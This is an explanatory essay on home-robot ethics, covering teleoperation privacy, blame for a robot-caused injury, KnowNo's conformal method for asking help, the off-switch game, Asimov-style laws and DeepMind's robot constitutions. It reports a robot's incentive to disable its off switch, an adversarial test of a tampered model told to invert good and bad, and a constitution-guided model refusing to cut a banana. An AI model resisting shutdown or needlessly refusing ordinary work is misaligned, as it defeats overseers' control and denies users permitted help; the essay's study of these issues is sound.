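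A remotely operated robot can unsettle people even when they know the operator. TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* (2025) describes how its writer once drove a remote-controlled robot around his own home and freaked out his family, although he was the one looking through it.

The six-year-old can't meaningfully consent to a stranger looking into his grandmother's living room. His mother can decide for him, but his grandmother can't, even though she owns the robot. The simplest rule is that no session starts while a child is in the room unless a parent has agreed to that session. If the boy says he doesn't want the robot to look at him, it should turn away. He may not have the authority to run the household, but the robot can easily respect this wish.

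These precautions would make remote help less convenient, and 1X might reasonably worry that owners will switch them off. The case for keeping them is stronger when the person who loses privacy isn't the owner. A woman who lives alone and likes her Expert could skip most of the announcements for herself, but she shouldn't be able to skip them for her guests.

### Who is responsible for a broken wrist?

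Suppose the resident approves the session, then picks up the free end of the sheet to help and winds it around her hand. The operator looks around for eight seconds and doesn't notice. He tugs, the sheet comes loose suddenly, and the robot's balance software makes it step backwards. The sheet jerks the resident's arm and breaks her wrist.

NEO's soft body would have helped little here, because a soft robot can still pull. The safety figures on 1X's product page include a low score for head injuries and joints that can't pinch fingers, but the page also gives NEO's arm a payload of 18 pounds (about 8 kg).

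#### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argues that we can fairly hold someone responsible for a machine only if they could know what it would do and control it. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine fixes its behaviour, and an operator who uses it properly can predict the result. A machine that learns may act on rules that nobody wrote or could foresee. Matthias concludes that for some of its actions, nobody has enough control to be held responsible.

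The operator chose to tug, so the gap doesn't cover the whole accident. It might cover the robot's backward step, which he didn't order. If the robot learned to balance from millions of examples, no engineer decided that it should step back at that moment either.

The obvious objection is that 1X didn't have to predict this particular step, only to realise that a robot that steps to keep its balance will sometimes do so while a person is attached to whatever it is holding. Similarly, the owner of a large dog can't predict whom it will bite, but can still be careless in leaving the gate open. On this view, 1X is at fault if it didn't test for such cases.

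Matthias could answer that some accidents will happen even after all reasonable testing, and that it is unfair to blame anyone for them. That seems right about blame, but the resident also needs someone to pay for her treatment and explain what happened. Product liability law can require a manufacturer to pay for a defect without proof of carelessness. Tigard (2021) argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* that our ways of holding people responsible are varied enough to cope with such machines. We can demand an explanation or a change of practice from a company even if no individual deserves condemnation.

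Contracts can still create a gap in liability. 1X's pre-order terms limit the company's liability to the $200 deposit, as far as the law allows. These terms govern the pre-order, and buyers must accept separate terms of sale later. If those later terms set a similar limit for injuries and a court enforced it, the resident would receive almost no compensation. That would be particularly unfair if her daughter had signed the contract.

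#### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worries about the opposite problem, in which one person bears too much responsibility. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she describes how the human nearest to an automated system can take the blame for its failure. This protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Her cases include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France flight 447. In both, public accounts focused on the operators' errors, although the system's design had made those errors more likely.

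The laundry operator could easily become a crumple zone. The recording shows his hand moving and the robot's arm following it, so 1X could dismiss him, blame human error and change nothing else. But he didn't choose the blurring, the delay, the balance software or the number of sessions in his shift.

The resident could end up in the same position. She approved the session and picked up the sheet, so a company lawyer might describe the injury as her own mistake. But people naturally help with a sheet, and a designer should expect it.

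A critic can reply that operators are sometimes to blame, and that Elish's term "moral crumple zone" could become an excuse for all of them. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company, while the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. That looks like a moral crumple zone, but investigators also found that a television programme had been streaming on her phone. She could bear some of the blame even though Uber had relied on her to stay alert during tiring monitoring, which people are bad at.

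Elish's idea doesn't provide a way to divide the blame, but it helps to ask whether another careful operator would probably have done the same. If most would have missed the hand after looking for eight seconds, the arrangement is mainly at fault. If the robot had warned him that she was within reach and he ignored the warning to finish sooner, he is partly at fault, and the company would have to explain why he was in such a hurry.

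#### Meaningful human control

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) propose two conditions for people to be in control of an autonomous system.

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people involved and to the relevant facts around it.
- **Tracing:** at least one person who designed or uses the system understands what it can do, and also understands that others may rightly hold that person responsible for its effects.

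The broken wrist case fails the tracking condition because neither the operator nor the software responded to the resident's excellent reason for the robot not to pull. The operator had his hands on the controls, but that wasn't enough for meaningful control. A robot that dropped the sheet whenever someone else took hold of it would meet the condition better, even with no operator connected.

It is less clear whether the accident meets the tracing condition. The operator knew how to steer the arm but may not have known when the balance software would make the robot step, and the engineers who knew about the software had never seen the kitchen. If nobody at 1X understood how the arm's movement and the automatic step could combine there, the accident fails this condition too. The company could fix this by training operators on the robot's automatic movements and making one manager responsible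 for approving the whole arrangement.

One objection is that people have conflicting reasons, and the tracking condition doesn't specify which should take priority. The resident wants the robot to let go, her daughter wants the laundry done, and 1X wants a short session. The resident's safety obviously comes first here. The decision would be harder if she insisted on holding the sheet and told the operator to carry on, because her safety and her authority would then both be relevant reasons.

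The tracing condition may also be too easy to satisfy on paper. A company could give a junior manager a title and a form to sign, which would make that manager a new crumple zone. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can answer that signing a form wouldn't meet their condition. The manager would have to know how the robot behaves when someone is holding the other end of a sheet, and have enough power to stop the sessions until it behaves safely.

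## Robots that ask for help when they are uncertain

Before a robot can ask an operator or the resident for help, it has to detect that it needs help. The laundry robot did so because the sheet hadn't moved after two pulls. Engineers can write triggers like that for problems they foresee, but no one can list every situation in a home that might leave a robot uncertain. A more general approach is for the robot to estimate how likely it is to be wrong and weigh that against the burden of asking.

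The earlier formula for checking tablets does this. With $p$ for the robot's chance of error, $q$ for the human's, $L$ for the loss from an error and $c$ for the cost of asking, the robot should ask when

$$pL > c + qL$$

Suppose the chance of a mistake is 0.02 if the robot acts alone ($p$) and 0.01 if it asks ($q$), and asking counts as 1 unit of harm ($c$). If the wrong tablet would do 500 units of harm ($L$), the expected harm is 10 from acting alone and 1 + 5 = 6 from asking, so the robot should ask. If a cup on the wrong shelf would do 20 units, the expected harm is 0.4 from acting alone and 1.2 from asking, so the robot should put the cup away without asking. The two choices are equally good when $L$ is $c/(p-q)$, or 100.

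A designer can set $L$ in advance for each kind of task and estimate $c$ and $q$ by studying users. Estimating $p$ is harder because the robot has to do it again for every instruction. Many robots plan with a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, and such models can assign very high confidence to wrong answers.

### How KnowNo decides whether to ask

The best-known attempt to solve this problem is KnowNo, a system from Princeton University and Google DeepMind presented in *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit et al., 2023). Its language models are now old, but later systems still build on its method.

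Suppose the resident says "Put the bowl in the microwave", and a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter. The robot gives the language model a description of the counter, her instruction and a few worked examples. The model writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the software adds E for "an option not listed here". The software then prompts the model for a letter and uses the probability of each letter as that option's score. It scores letters rather than whole sentences because a model tends to give a long sentence a lower probability than a short one with the same meaning.

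KnowNo uses conformal prediction instead of trusting these probabilities directly. This statistical method turns them into a set of options with a known chance of including the right one. It needs a calibration set, a collection of examples where people have already marked the right answer.

Take 400 examples and a target of 85%. For each example, subtract the probability that the model gave to the right option from 1. A result of 0.1 means that the model was nearly sure of the right answer, and 0.9 means that it nearly ruled it out. Put the 400 results in order from the smallest, and pick the one in position

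$$\lceil (400 + 1) \times 0.85 \rceil = \lceil 340.85 \rceil = 341$$

If the 341st result is 0.72, the robot from then on keeps every option whose probability is at least 1 − 0.72 = 0.28. If exactly one option remains, the robot acts on it; otherwise it asks a human for help.

This works because a new situation from the same source as the 400 examples is equally likely to fall in any of the 401 positions among them. It has a 341/401 chance, just over 85%, of falling in one of the lowest 341, where the right option scores at least 0.28 and stays in the set. The method's main attraction is that this holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate.

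The table applies the threshold of 0.28 to three instructions, with invented probabilities.

| Option | "Put the bowl in the microwave" | "Put the plastic bowl in the microwave" | "Heat it up" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: microwave the plastic bowl | 0.46 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| B: microwave the metal bowl | 0.37 | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| C: microwave both bowls | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| D: put a pan on the hob | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
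| E: something else | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Options that remain | A and B | A | A |
| What the robot does | Asks which bowl | Acts | Acts |

In the last column, the robot acts on an option to which the model assigns a probability of only 40%. The rule allows this because the 85% target applies to many situations taken together, not to each one. The rule also has no term for $L$. Putting the metal bowl in the microwave could start a fire, but KnowNo treats that mistake like any other unless the designer sets a stricter target for dangerous tasks.

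An unlucky sample of 400 examples could also make the threshold too high. Ren and colleagues therefore use a stricter version that gives them 99% confidence of meeting the target with the examples they collected. With the numbers above, that means taking roughly the 357th result instead of the 341st, so more options remain and the robot asks for help more often.

Most chores involve a series of decisions. If a robot chose correctly 85% of the time at each of five independent steps, it would get the whole chore right only 44% of the time. Ren and colleagues avoid this by scoring each calibration example on the step where the model gave the right answer its lowest probability, so that the 85% applies to the whole sequence.

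### Success rates and help rates

In simulation, a robot arm moved blocks and bowls by following vague instructions, such as to move "a few" blocks. KnowNo came closer overall to its 85% target than the alternatives. One of these, Simple Set, treats the model's probabilities as accurate and adds options, starting with the most likely, until their probabilities total a chosen percentage. KnowNo needed up to 24% less human help than Simple Set at some success levels.

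The researchers also ran two tests on real robots. In one, an arm sorted toy food according to a simulated person's tastes, though the model had information about only some of them. In the other, a wheeled robot in an office kitchen put things away or threw them out.

| Test | Method | Tasks completed | How often it asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting toy food | KnowNo | 74% | 58% of steps |
| Sorting toy food | Simple Set | 72% | 72% of steps |
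| Sorting toy food | Never asks | 38% | – |
| Office kitchen | KnowNo | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| Office kitchen | Simple Set | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| Office kitchen | Never asks | 51% | – |

Asking nearly doubled the success rate in the sorting test. But the robot asked at least one question in 92% of its sorting runs, and few people would want a household helper that asks so often. The instructions were deliberately ambiguous, so the robot should ask less often in ordinary use.

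In the kitchen, KnowNo had a target of 85% and chose the right plan 87% of the time, but it completed only 76% of the tasks because the robot sometimes failed to carry out the right plan. The guarantee covers only the choice of plan and assumes that the robot can execute it. A resident who read "85% guaranteed" on the box would reasonably expect the robot to complete 85% of its tasks.

The researchers also tried GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that was biased towards the letters D and E. With this worse model, the share of right plans stayed at 87%, but the help rate rose from 67% to 86%. The extra requests are tiresome, but asking for help is a safer way for a robot to fail than acting on a wrong plan, as long as someone is there to answer.

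### Successors in 2025 and 2026

KnowNo did worse in later tests. *AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 pairs of kitchen instructions, and one instruction in each pair is ambiguous. For example, the robot has to pour coffee into "a mug" when there is a glass one and a ceramic one. The paper sorts the ambiguities by whether a good robot should ask about them. Under its scheme, the robot should always ask about preferences, such as which mug to use, but seldom about common sense, such as whether to wash vegetables for a salad. It should also work out most safety matters itself, such as which plate can go in the microwave, though people will forgive an obvious question more readily if it concerns safety.

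KnowNo and two related methods did poorly on these instructions. Whatever the type of ambiguity, they typically either always asked for help or never did. A cruder method, having the model label its own answer "certain" or "uncertain", was more accurate in most cases. The newest models tested were GPT-4 and Llama 3, so current ones may do better.

An overconfident model would likely produce this all-or-nothing pattern. Suppose it puts almost all its probability on one option every time. If that option is wrong in more than 15% of the calibration examples, the threshold has to fall almost to zero to include the right answers, and the robot asks for help with nearly everything. If it is wrong less often, only one option remains every time and the robot never asks. Conformal prediction can meet its guarantee about the average in both cases, but it can't separate hard cases from easy ones if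 the model's scores don't differ between them.

*CoFineLLM* (2025) trains the language model to account for the conformal step, so that fewer options pass the threshold, and reports substantial reductions in how often the robot needs help. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) stores an expert's corrections in a memory that the robot can consult, then recalibrates the threshold for asking. This suits skills better than preferences. A correction to how the robot grips a wet glass still applies the next day, but a resident who wanted the ceramic mug on Monday may want the glass one on Tuesday.

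A robot may be uncertain because an instruction is ambiguous or because the task is too difficult for it. Asking "Which bowl?" doesn't help if it can't pick up either bowl. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) mentions work that separates these two causes, and *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) builds a similar distinction into the robot's behaviour. The system samseveral possible movements, predicts what each would lead to and describes the results in words. A second model then chooses the description that best fits the instruction, or "none of the above", using a threshold set by conformal prediction.

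The robot acts if one possible movement remains and asks for clarification if several do. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to correct its movements and later learns from the correction. Yuan and colleagues report a 30% improvement in ambiguous scenarios over earlier methods without calibration. The difference between clarification and correction matters in a home because the requests may have to go to different people. The resident can clarify from her chair by saying "the plastic one", but she may need a remote operator to correct the robot by guiding its hand.

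A robot that asks for help also needs a useful answer. *OntoPlan* (2026) describes a planner that asks for clarification before it makes a plan. It reached the goal in eight of ten ambiguous tasks when users answered its questions, but in only one of ten when it received a fixed automatic reply. Ten tasks is a very small sample, but the gap suggests that most of the benefit comes from the user's answers. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain* (2026) points out that KnowNo assumes the user always answers correctly, and it aims for questions that people find easy to answer. For example, someone with poor eyesight may find "The heavy mug or the light one?" easier than "The blue one or the green one?"

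### The off-switch game

These systems ask for help to get a task right. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) addresses the more basic question of why a robot pursuing a goal would let anyone stop it. A robot that has to fetch coffee can't do so once it is switched off. If fetching coffee is its only goal, it has a reason to disable the switch, even without an instinct for survival.

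"The Off-Switch Game" proposes a robot that pursues what is good for the human but is uncertain what that is. In the game, the robot moves first. It can act at once, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

Suppose the robot is considering whether to run a bath, and there is a 60% chance that the bath is worth +10 to the resident and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth

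$$0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times (-10) = 2$$

If the robot waits and she judges perfectly, she allows every good bath and stops every bad one, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot gains 4 by leaving her in control of the switch, even though she would probably have liked the bath.

Now suppose she makes the wrong choice at a rate $e$, whether the bath is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

$$0.6 \times (1-e) \times 10 + 0.4 \times e \times (-10) = 6 - 10e$$

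This falls to 2 when $e$ is 0.4, and above that rate the robot does better by acting. The robot's own chance of being wrong about the bath is also 0.4, so the game gives the same result as the cost rule when asking is free, that whoever errs less should decide. A robot that is 95% sure the bath is good gains from waiting only if she errs less than 5% of the time.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove in general that if the human is rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the action could turn out good or bad. They also model a human who errs mostly when little is at stake, which is more realistic than a fixed error rate. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any pattern of beliefs and human errors, and shows that the robot's choice depends on five statistics.

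A robot's uncertainty has to match how much it knows. An overconfident robot is hard to correct, but a designer can't make a robot safe just by making it very uncertain. An underconfident robot is ineffective. If it had no idea what the resident likes, it would keep proposing things she doesn't want, and she would soon leave it switched off.

#### Should the robot obey a child who says "stop"?

The paper gives the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where a big red off switch would be irresponsible. The example seems to be an argument against letting a six-year-old stop a home robot. A child that age is often wrong, and under the calculation above, a robot that is 95% sure it is right would ignore him.

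But that calculation assumes that a needless stop costs as much as a harmful action, which is seldom true in a kitchen. Suppose finishing the dishes now is worth only +1, while there is a 5% chance that carrying on would cause harm worth −10. Acting is worth 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45. Obeying the boy is worth

$$0.95 \times (1-e) - 0.5 \times e = 0.95 - 1.45e$$

which is more than 0.45 as long as he errs less than about a third of the time. A car on a busy road can't pause as cheaply as a robot holding a plate, so the toddler's case and the boy's are compatible.

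A home robot's stop button should work whatever the robot calculates, because the robot's estimate of its own reliability may itself be wrong. The off-switch game is more useful for deciding whether a robot should propose an action and wait than for deciding whether it should obey the button. In the game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, find out more, and then decide for itself.

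### Averages and unfamiliar homes

A guarantee of 85% can hide very uneven performance. If nine in ten of a robot's decisions concern tidying and it gets 90% of those right, it can meet the target while getting only 40% of its medicine decisions right:

$$0.9 \times 0.90 + 0.1 \times 0.40 = 0.85$$

The manufacturer can fix this by calibrating separately for medicine, with a much stricter target. Under the basic rule, a 99% target needs at least 99 medicine examples, and a 99.9% target needs at least 999. With only the minimum number, the threshold would depend on the single worst example, and the robot might ask about almost every tablet. That would be annoying but tolerable for a job that comes up twice a day.

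The guarantee also assumes that new situations come from the same source as the calibration examples. A robot calibrated in an office kitchen may have had no examples like the home of a resident who keeps her tablets in a biscuit tin. Even if the guarantee holds on average over thousands of homes, it may not hold in an unusual one like hers. Her home can also change, for instance when her grandchild comes to stay and leaves toys on the stairs.

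Ren and colleagues suggest that a robot could collect its calibration examples from the person it lives with. They needed about an hour and a half to label 400 single-step examples and about four hours for tasks with several steps. A resident who answered ten questions a day would need 40 days to label 400 examples. A sensible compromise would be for the robot to start with the maker's examples, ask more often than necessary during the first weeks, and calibrate again once it has seen enough of the resident's home.

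### Confident errors

Many newer robots use a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements. These robots don't choose from a written list of options, so they need another way to detect that they are going wrong.

*Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments* (2026) explains why a robot's average uncertainty over a whole run is an unreliable sign of failure. The robot can appear confident for most of a failed run, with only brief spikes of uncertainty as the failure begins, and averaging hides those spikes. The proposed method looks instead for the most uncertain short stretch, which predicts failure better in simulated tasks. But if the spike comes just as a mug starts to tip, the robot has no time to ask for help and can only stop and steady the mug.

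Another common way to estimate uncertainty is to generate several movements with the model and measure how much they vary. This can mislead, because a robot may alternate between two equally good ways to pick up a cup, or repeat the same bad one every time. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) argues that such variation mostly reflects randomness rather than gaps in the model's knowledge. It proposes making slightly altered copies of the model and checking whether their outputs differ, since they are more likely to differ where the model has learned little from training.

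A robot can also fail to detect that it has completed a step. In tests of household robots, *PAIR* (2026) examined 6,397 decisions by a planner that had no direct access to the software of the appliances around it. The planner classified its current step as unfinished 95% of the time. It identified nine of the 119 completed navigation and picking steps as complete. However, when it first reported a value from a display, such as a timer or a temperature, it was right 109 times out of 111.

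This planner would be a poor judge of when to ask for help. In 56 cases, it tried to turn on a device that never came on. It gave up in 34 of them, often after a single five-second attempt, and kept trying until the end of the test in the other 22. Asking the resident would have been better than either, because they may know that the plug is loose. Since the planner reads displays so well, a designer could use a fixed rule to decide when it asks, such as asking for help if the display hasn't changed after two attempts.

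### How many questions people will answer

Answering a robot's questions takes effort, and how much depends on the person. In *To Ask or Not To Ask*, Banerjee, Jenamani and colleagues (2024) studied a robot that feeds people who can't feed themselves. The robot can ask the person how best to pick up an unfamiliar food. To find out how tiring such questions are, the researchers questioned 89 people without mobility limitations, 14 people with them, and three occupational therapists who simulated such limitations. Participants answered while doing other tasks, such as adding numbers or transcribing a video.

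The resulting system comes close to using the cost rule. It compares a low estimate of how well its top-rated way to pick up the food will work with a high estimate for the next best. If the high estimate exceeds the low one by more than the predicted burden of a question, the robot asks for help. In a test with 19 people, one of whom had multiple sclerosis, it was 26% more successful than a robot that never asked and increased the users' workload 47% less than one that always asked.

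People with mobility limitations and the therapists had found questions slightly more tiring than everyone else did, scoring them 0.40 on average against 0.36. In simulations, the system asked less when it used the workload model based on this group, and its average success was only 0.34, compared with 0.67 under the model based on everyone else. Never asking gave 0.29 and always asking gave 0.73. The robot would have spared disabled users some questions but been about half as successful at picking up their food. Many of them might gladly answer another question to get it. Banerjee and colleagues include a weight that balances success against workload, and the person being fed should be able to set it.

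Asking at better moments can reduce this conflict. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026), 20 people, mostly novices, supervised a four-legged robot exploring an outdoor area while they also checked its photographs. The robot had learned to predict how far it would get alone and how much a person's help would add. The researchers compared it with a robot that raised an alert whenever it had been stuck or unproductive for a fixed time.

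| Average per ten-minute session | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts that led to help and progress | – | 47% | 63% |
| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Workload score | 52 | 44 | 39 |

The robot that never raised an alert was the most tiring to supervise because people had to keep checking on it, which is a good argument against eliminating questions altogether. Trust did not differ significantly between the three systems, perhaps because people find it easy to understand a robot that asks for help whenever it stops. The learned system still raised more than one alert a minute, which would be too many for a home. But the principle of considering who can answer before asking should still apply there, since a question about the oven is pointless if the only person in the house is a six-year-old.

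Tired people also give worse answers, which raises the loss needed to justify a question. Under the cost rule, with $p$ at 0.02 and $c$ at 1, the robot should ask about losses above 100 when the resident errs 1% of the time. If tiredness raises her error rate to 1.8%, the loss has to exceed 500, and at 2% no loss is large enough. A robot that asks about every cup in the morning may therefore have tired her out by the time it needs her to check a tablet. The designer could set a daily limit on minor questions and no limit on serious ones.

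### Uncertainty about what someone wants

A robot may be unsure of something it can measure, such as the temperature of a bath, or of what a person wants, such as whether a resident wants a bath at all. KnowNo handles both kinds of doubt in the same way, by comparing the robot's choice with an answer that a person has marked as correct. In the toy-food test, the simulated person liked eggs and fruit and disliked doughnuts, so each item had a right place. Real people's preferences are often less settled. If the robot asks the resident which of two nightdresses she prefers, she may name one just to end the conversation, and the robot may then bring her that one every night.

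Sometimes there is no single correct answer. A resident may like her living room cluttered while her daughter wants it clear, and more examples wouldn't show which of them is right. The off-switch game includes only one human, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave the effect of adding another to future work.

Like the cost rule, the game doesn't account for the resident's authority. A designer should therefore not use either calculation for decisions that belong to her, such as refusing a tablet. The robot can use probabilities to decide whether to ask which towel she means, but it should ask whether she wants a bath even when it is sure she will say yes.

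## Written rules for robot behaviour, from Asimov's laws to robot constitutions

A designer who wants a robot to ask before every bath, even when it is sure of the answer, can make that a written rule. Written rules suit a home because the resident can read them, her daughter can object to them, and the manufacturer can change them without rebuilding the robot. But people have known for over 80 years that such rules easily go wrong.

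Isaac Asimov, a science fiction writer, set out the most famous rules for robot behaviour in his 1942 story "Runaround". The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human, or to let one come to harm by doing nothing. Under the Second Law, a robot must obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. Under the Third, it must protect itself unless that conflicts with either of the others. The Conversation's *Beyond Asimov* describes the laws as an attempt at a moral framework for robots, but they were also a plot device, and many of Asimov's robot stories are about how they fail.

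### How ranked rules deadlock

In "Runaround", two men on Mercury send a robot called Speedy to a pool of selenium, which they need to stay alive. They give the order casually, so it has little force. Speedy was expensive, so its makers strengthened the Third Law. There is a danger near the pool, and Speedy walks towards the pool while the order outweighs the danger, but retreats when it gets too close. It ends up running in circles at the distance where the two balance.

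As a simple model, suppose the order pulls with a constant strength $O$, and the danger pushes back with strength $D/r$ at distance $r$. They balance when

$$O = \frac{D}{r}, \text{ so } r = \frac{D}{O}$$

If $D$ is 100 and $O$ is 2, Speedy gets stuck 50 metres from the danger. An order twice as firm would only bring it to 25 metres. One of the men frees Speedy by putting himself in danger, which makes the First Law outweigh everything else.

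Under a strict ranking, the Second Law would always override the Third, so Speedy would have gone straight to the pool, even if doing so destroyed the robot. The deadlock arises because the laws in the story vary in strength, which makes them more like the scored duties of the Andersons' medicine robot than a strict ranking.

Strict rankings can deadlock too, if the top rule forbids every option. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot that won't perform life-saving surgery because cutting the patient would injure him, even though letting him die also breaks Asimov's First Law. A home robot could face the same problem if a resident fell against the inside of the bathroom door, since pushing it open could hurt her and so could leaving her there. The lower laws can't resolve either case because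 the First Law always takes priority over them.

### Murphy and Woods's alternative laws

In 2009, the roboticist Robin Murphy and David Woods, who studies how people work with complex machines, proposed three laws to replace Asimov's. The table paraphrases both sets, which Ohio State University's *Want responsible robotics?* gives in full.

| Law | Asimov | Murphy and Woods |
|---|---|---|
| First | A robot may not harm people or let them come to harm | People may not deploy a robot unless robot and humans together meet the highest standards of safety and ethics |
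| Second | It must obey people, unless that breaks the First Law | It must respond to people in a way that fits their roles |
| Third | It must protect itself, unless that breaks the other two | It must have enough autonomy to protect itself, as long as it can pass control smoothly to others |

Murphy and Woods object that Asimov makes the robot responsible for safety, although the law treats it as a product and holds its owner or manufacturer liable. Their own first law therefore applies to people. Their second law replaces obedience with a check similar to the one Briggs and Scheutz gave their robot, which considers the social role of the person giving the order. An order can then be valid from the resident but not from her grandson.

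Murphy and Woods's third law covers the transfer of control from a robot to a person. In *Want responsible robotics?* (2009), Woods explains that a robot normally shouldn't drive off a ledge, but a person may sometimes need it to. Control then has to pass smoothly to "the appropriate human". The robot needs some autonomy during the seconds it takes an operator to take over. A robot carrying a tray, for example, should keep its balance and hold the tray level until the operator is ready. Murphy and Woods accept that a person may not always have complete control, for instance when conditions change faster than anyone can react.

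This is a better guide for a home robot than anything in Asimov, but a smooth transfer requires a person to take over, and the law provides no fallback if nobody is available. *Bridging the Ethical Gap* (2016) objects that both sets of laws assume a robot can make moral decisions, when those decisions depend on human and machine together. That criticism is reasonable for the second law, which requires the robot to judge who has which role, but it seems unfair to the first, which requires nothing of the robot.

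### BS 8611 and IEEE 7007

Standards bodies have since tried to make ethics usable for engineers. BSI published BS 8611, a guide to the ethical design of robots, in 2016 and revised it in 2023. The guide applies the usual hazard and risk assessment to "ethical harm", which includes damage to people's psychological well-being and to society. Under the guide, designers should look for hazards such as loss of privacy, deception and excessive reliance on the robot. Ethical harm would cover the case of the robot that keeps clearing away the resident's cold tea, which injures nobody but leads her to hide her cup. According to the guide, humans, not robots, are responsible for a robot's behaviour, and people should be able to find out who is responsible.

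IEEE 7007, published in 2021, provides a vocabulary in the form of an ontology, a set of defined concepts with logical relations between them that software can process. The concepts include norms, privacy, accountability and ethical violations. A manufacturer could use it to state that a resident may permit the robot to use the hob but her grandson may not, and another company's robot could interpret "permit" the same way.

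BS 8611 advises the designer, and IEEE 7007 defines what a norm is without supplying the norms of a particular home, so neither document specifies what the robot should do next in a kitchen.

### Robot constitutions and AutoRT

Sermanet and colleagues recall that in 2009 roboticists thought Asimov's laws were unusable because "they are in English – how the heck do you program that?" Large language models removed that obstacle. A robot constitution is a list of rules in ordinary language, which developers give to the model that plans the robot's actions. That model can use the rules to choose an action, or a second model can check whether a proposed action breaks one of them.

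An early robot constitution appeared in Google DeepMind's *AutoRT* (2024), a system for collecting training data. A model examined a robot's surroundings, proposed tasks for it to practise, and used the constitution to criticise the proposals. The first rule was Asimov's ban on injuring a human, according to Gizmodo's *Google Wrote a ‘Robot Constitution’ So Its Machines Won’t Kill You… Hopefully*. Slashdot's *Google's DeepMind Unveils Safer Robot Advances With 'Robot Constitution'* reports that the rules also required the model to avoid tasks involving humans, animals, sharp objects and electrical appliances.

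These were sensible rules for a robot gathering practice data, because it could always choose another task, but a home robot that avoided people, knives and appliances couldn't make the resident a sandwich. AutoRT's developers also wrote the rules by hand, so the constitution covered only the dangers they thought of.

### How the ASIMOV benchmark generates scenes and rules

Sermanet and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, tried to find the missing dangers automatically. Their ASIMOV benchmark tests whether a model judges instructions as people do, and they used the same process to generate rules for a constitution.

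1. The software takes an ordinary picture of a home or office, recorded by a robot or by a person wearing a camera.
2. A model suggests a change that would make the scene risky, such as adding a small child next to the robot, and an image generator draws it.
3. The model invents several contexts for the new picture, each with desirable, neutral and undesirable instructions.
4. It writes rules that would prevent the undesirable ones.

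People then vote on whether the instructions in the test are undesirable. The same instruction can be right in one context and wrong in another. Picking up a chainsaw to cut a table leg may suit a demolition robot, but not a butler clearing the dinner table.

A second set of questions comes from injury reports collected by about 100 American hospitals. In one question, a 68-year-old woman is about to climb on a kitchen chair to reach a high shelf, and the model must judge an instruction to stand on the edge of the chair. The software makes some questions harder by adding a fact that should reverse the answer.

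The best method for turning thousands of rules into a constitution is to go through them one by one, adding a rule only if the list doesn't already cover it and it causes no ethical conflict. In another step, called auto-amending, a model generates a situation in which following a rule would be wrong, rewrites the rule to allow for it, and repeats the process. For Asimov's First Law, this changed an absolute ban on injury into a duty to minimise harm, which would let a robot surgeon operate.

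### Scores with and without a constitution

Sermanet and colleagues compared 339 constitutions by how often the model's yes-or-no verdicts matched people's. They also ran an adversarial test to imitate a robot that someone has tampered with. They told the model to treat good as bad and vice versa, but still to obey its constitution if it had one.

| Constitution | Normal | Adversarial | Average |
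|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Asimov's laws after ten rounds of amending | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| 32 generated rules, amended twice | 85.8% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

Sermanet and colleagues emphasise the 84.3% average, but most of the improvement in it comes from the adversarial test. In normal use, the best constitution gained only about four percentage points. Even that may overstate the benefit, because this constitution was the best of a great many. The model without a constitution also had to answer a vaguer question, whether an instruction was undesirable rather than whether it broke a written rule.

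A constitution probably improves a sound model's judgement a little and helps a corrupted model much more. Specific rules help most with corruption. Someone who has persuaded a robot that harm is good may get round "do what is best for people", but the robot can follow "do not leave the fenced area" without judging what is good.

The top-scoring constitution is about 298,000 characters long, the length of a short novel. No resident would read it, though one of the main reasons for writing the rules in English is to let residents read them. The 32-rule version is about 12,500 characters long and scores only two points lower on average, so it would be the better choice for a home.

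Amending the rules did not always help either. It raised one generated constitution's average from 68.7% to 80.6%, but ten rounds of amendment made Asimov's laws perform worse. In the adversarial test the model interprets everything badly, and each exception gives it more room to do so.

In a live test by video call, the model correctly objected to using a knife on a hand but wrongly refused to let someone cut a banana, which it classed as fragile. It also objected to cutting an egg on the grounds that an egg is a living thing. Sermanet and colleagues regard this as a moral question on which people disagree.

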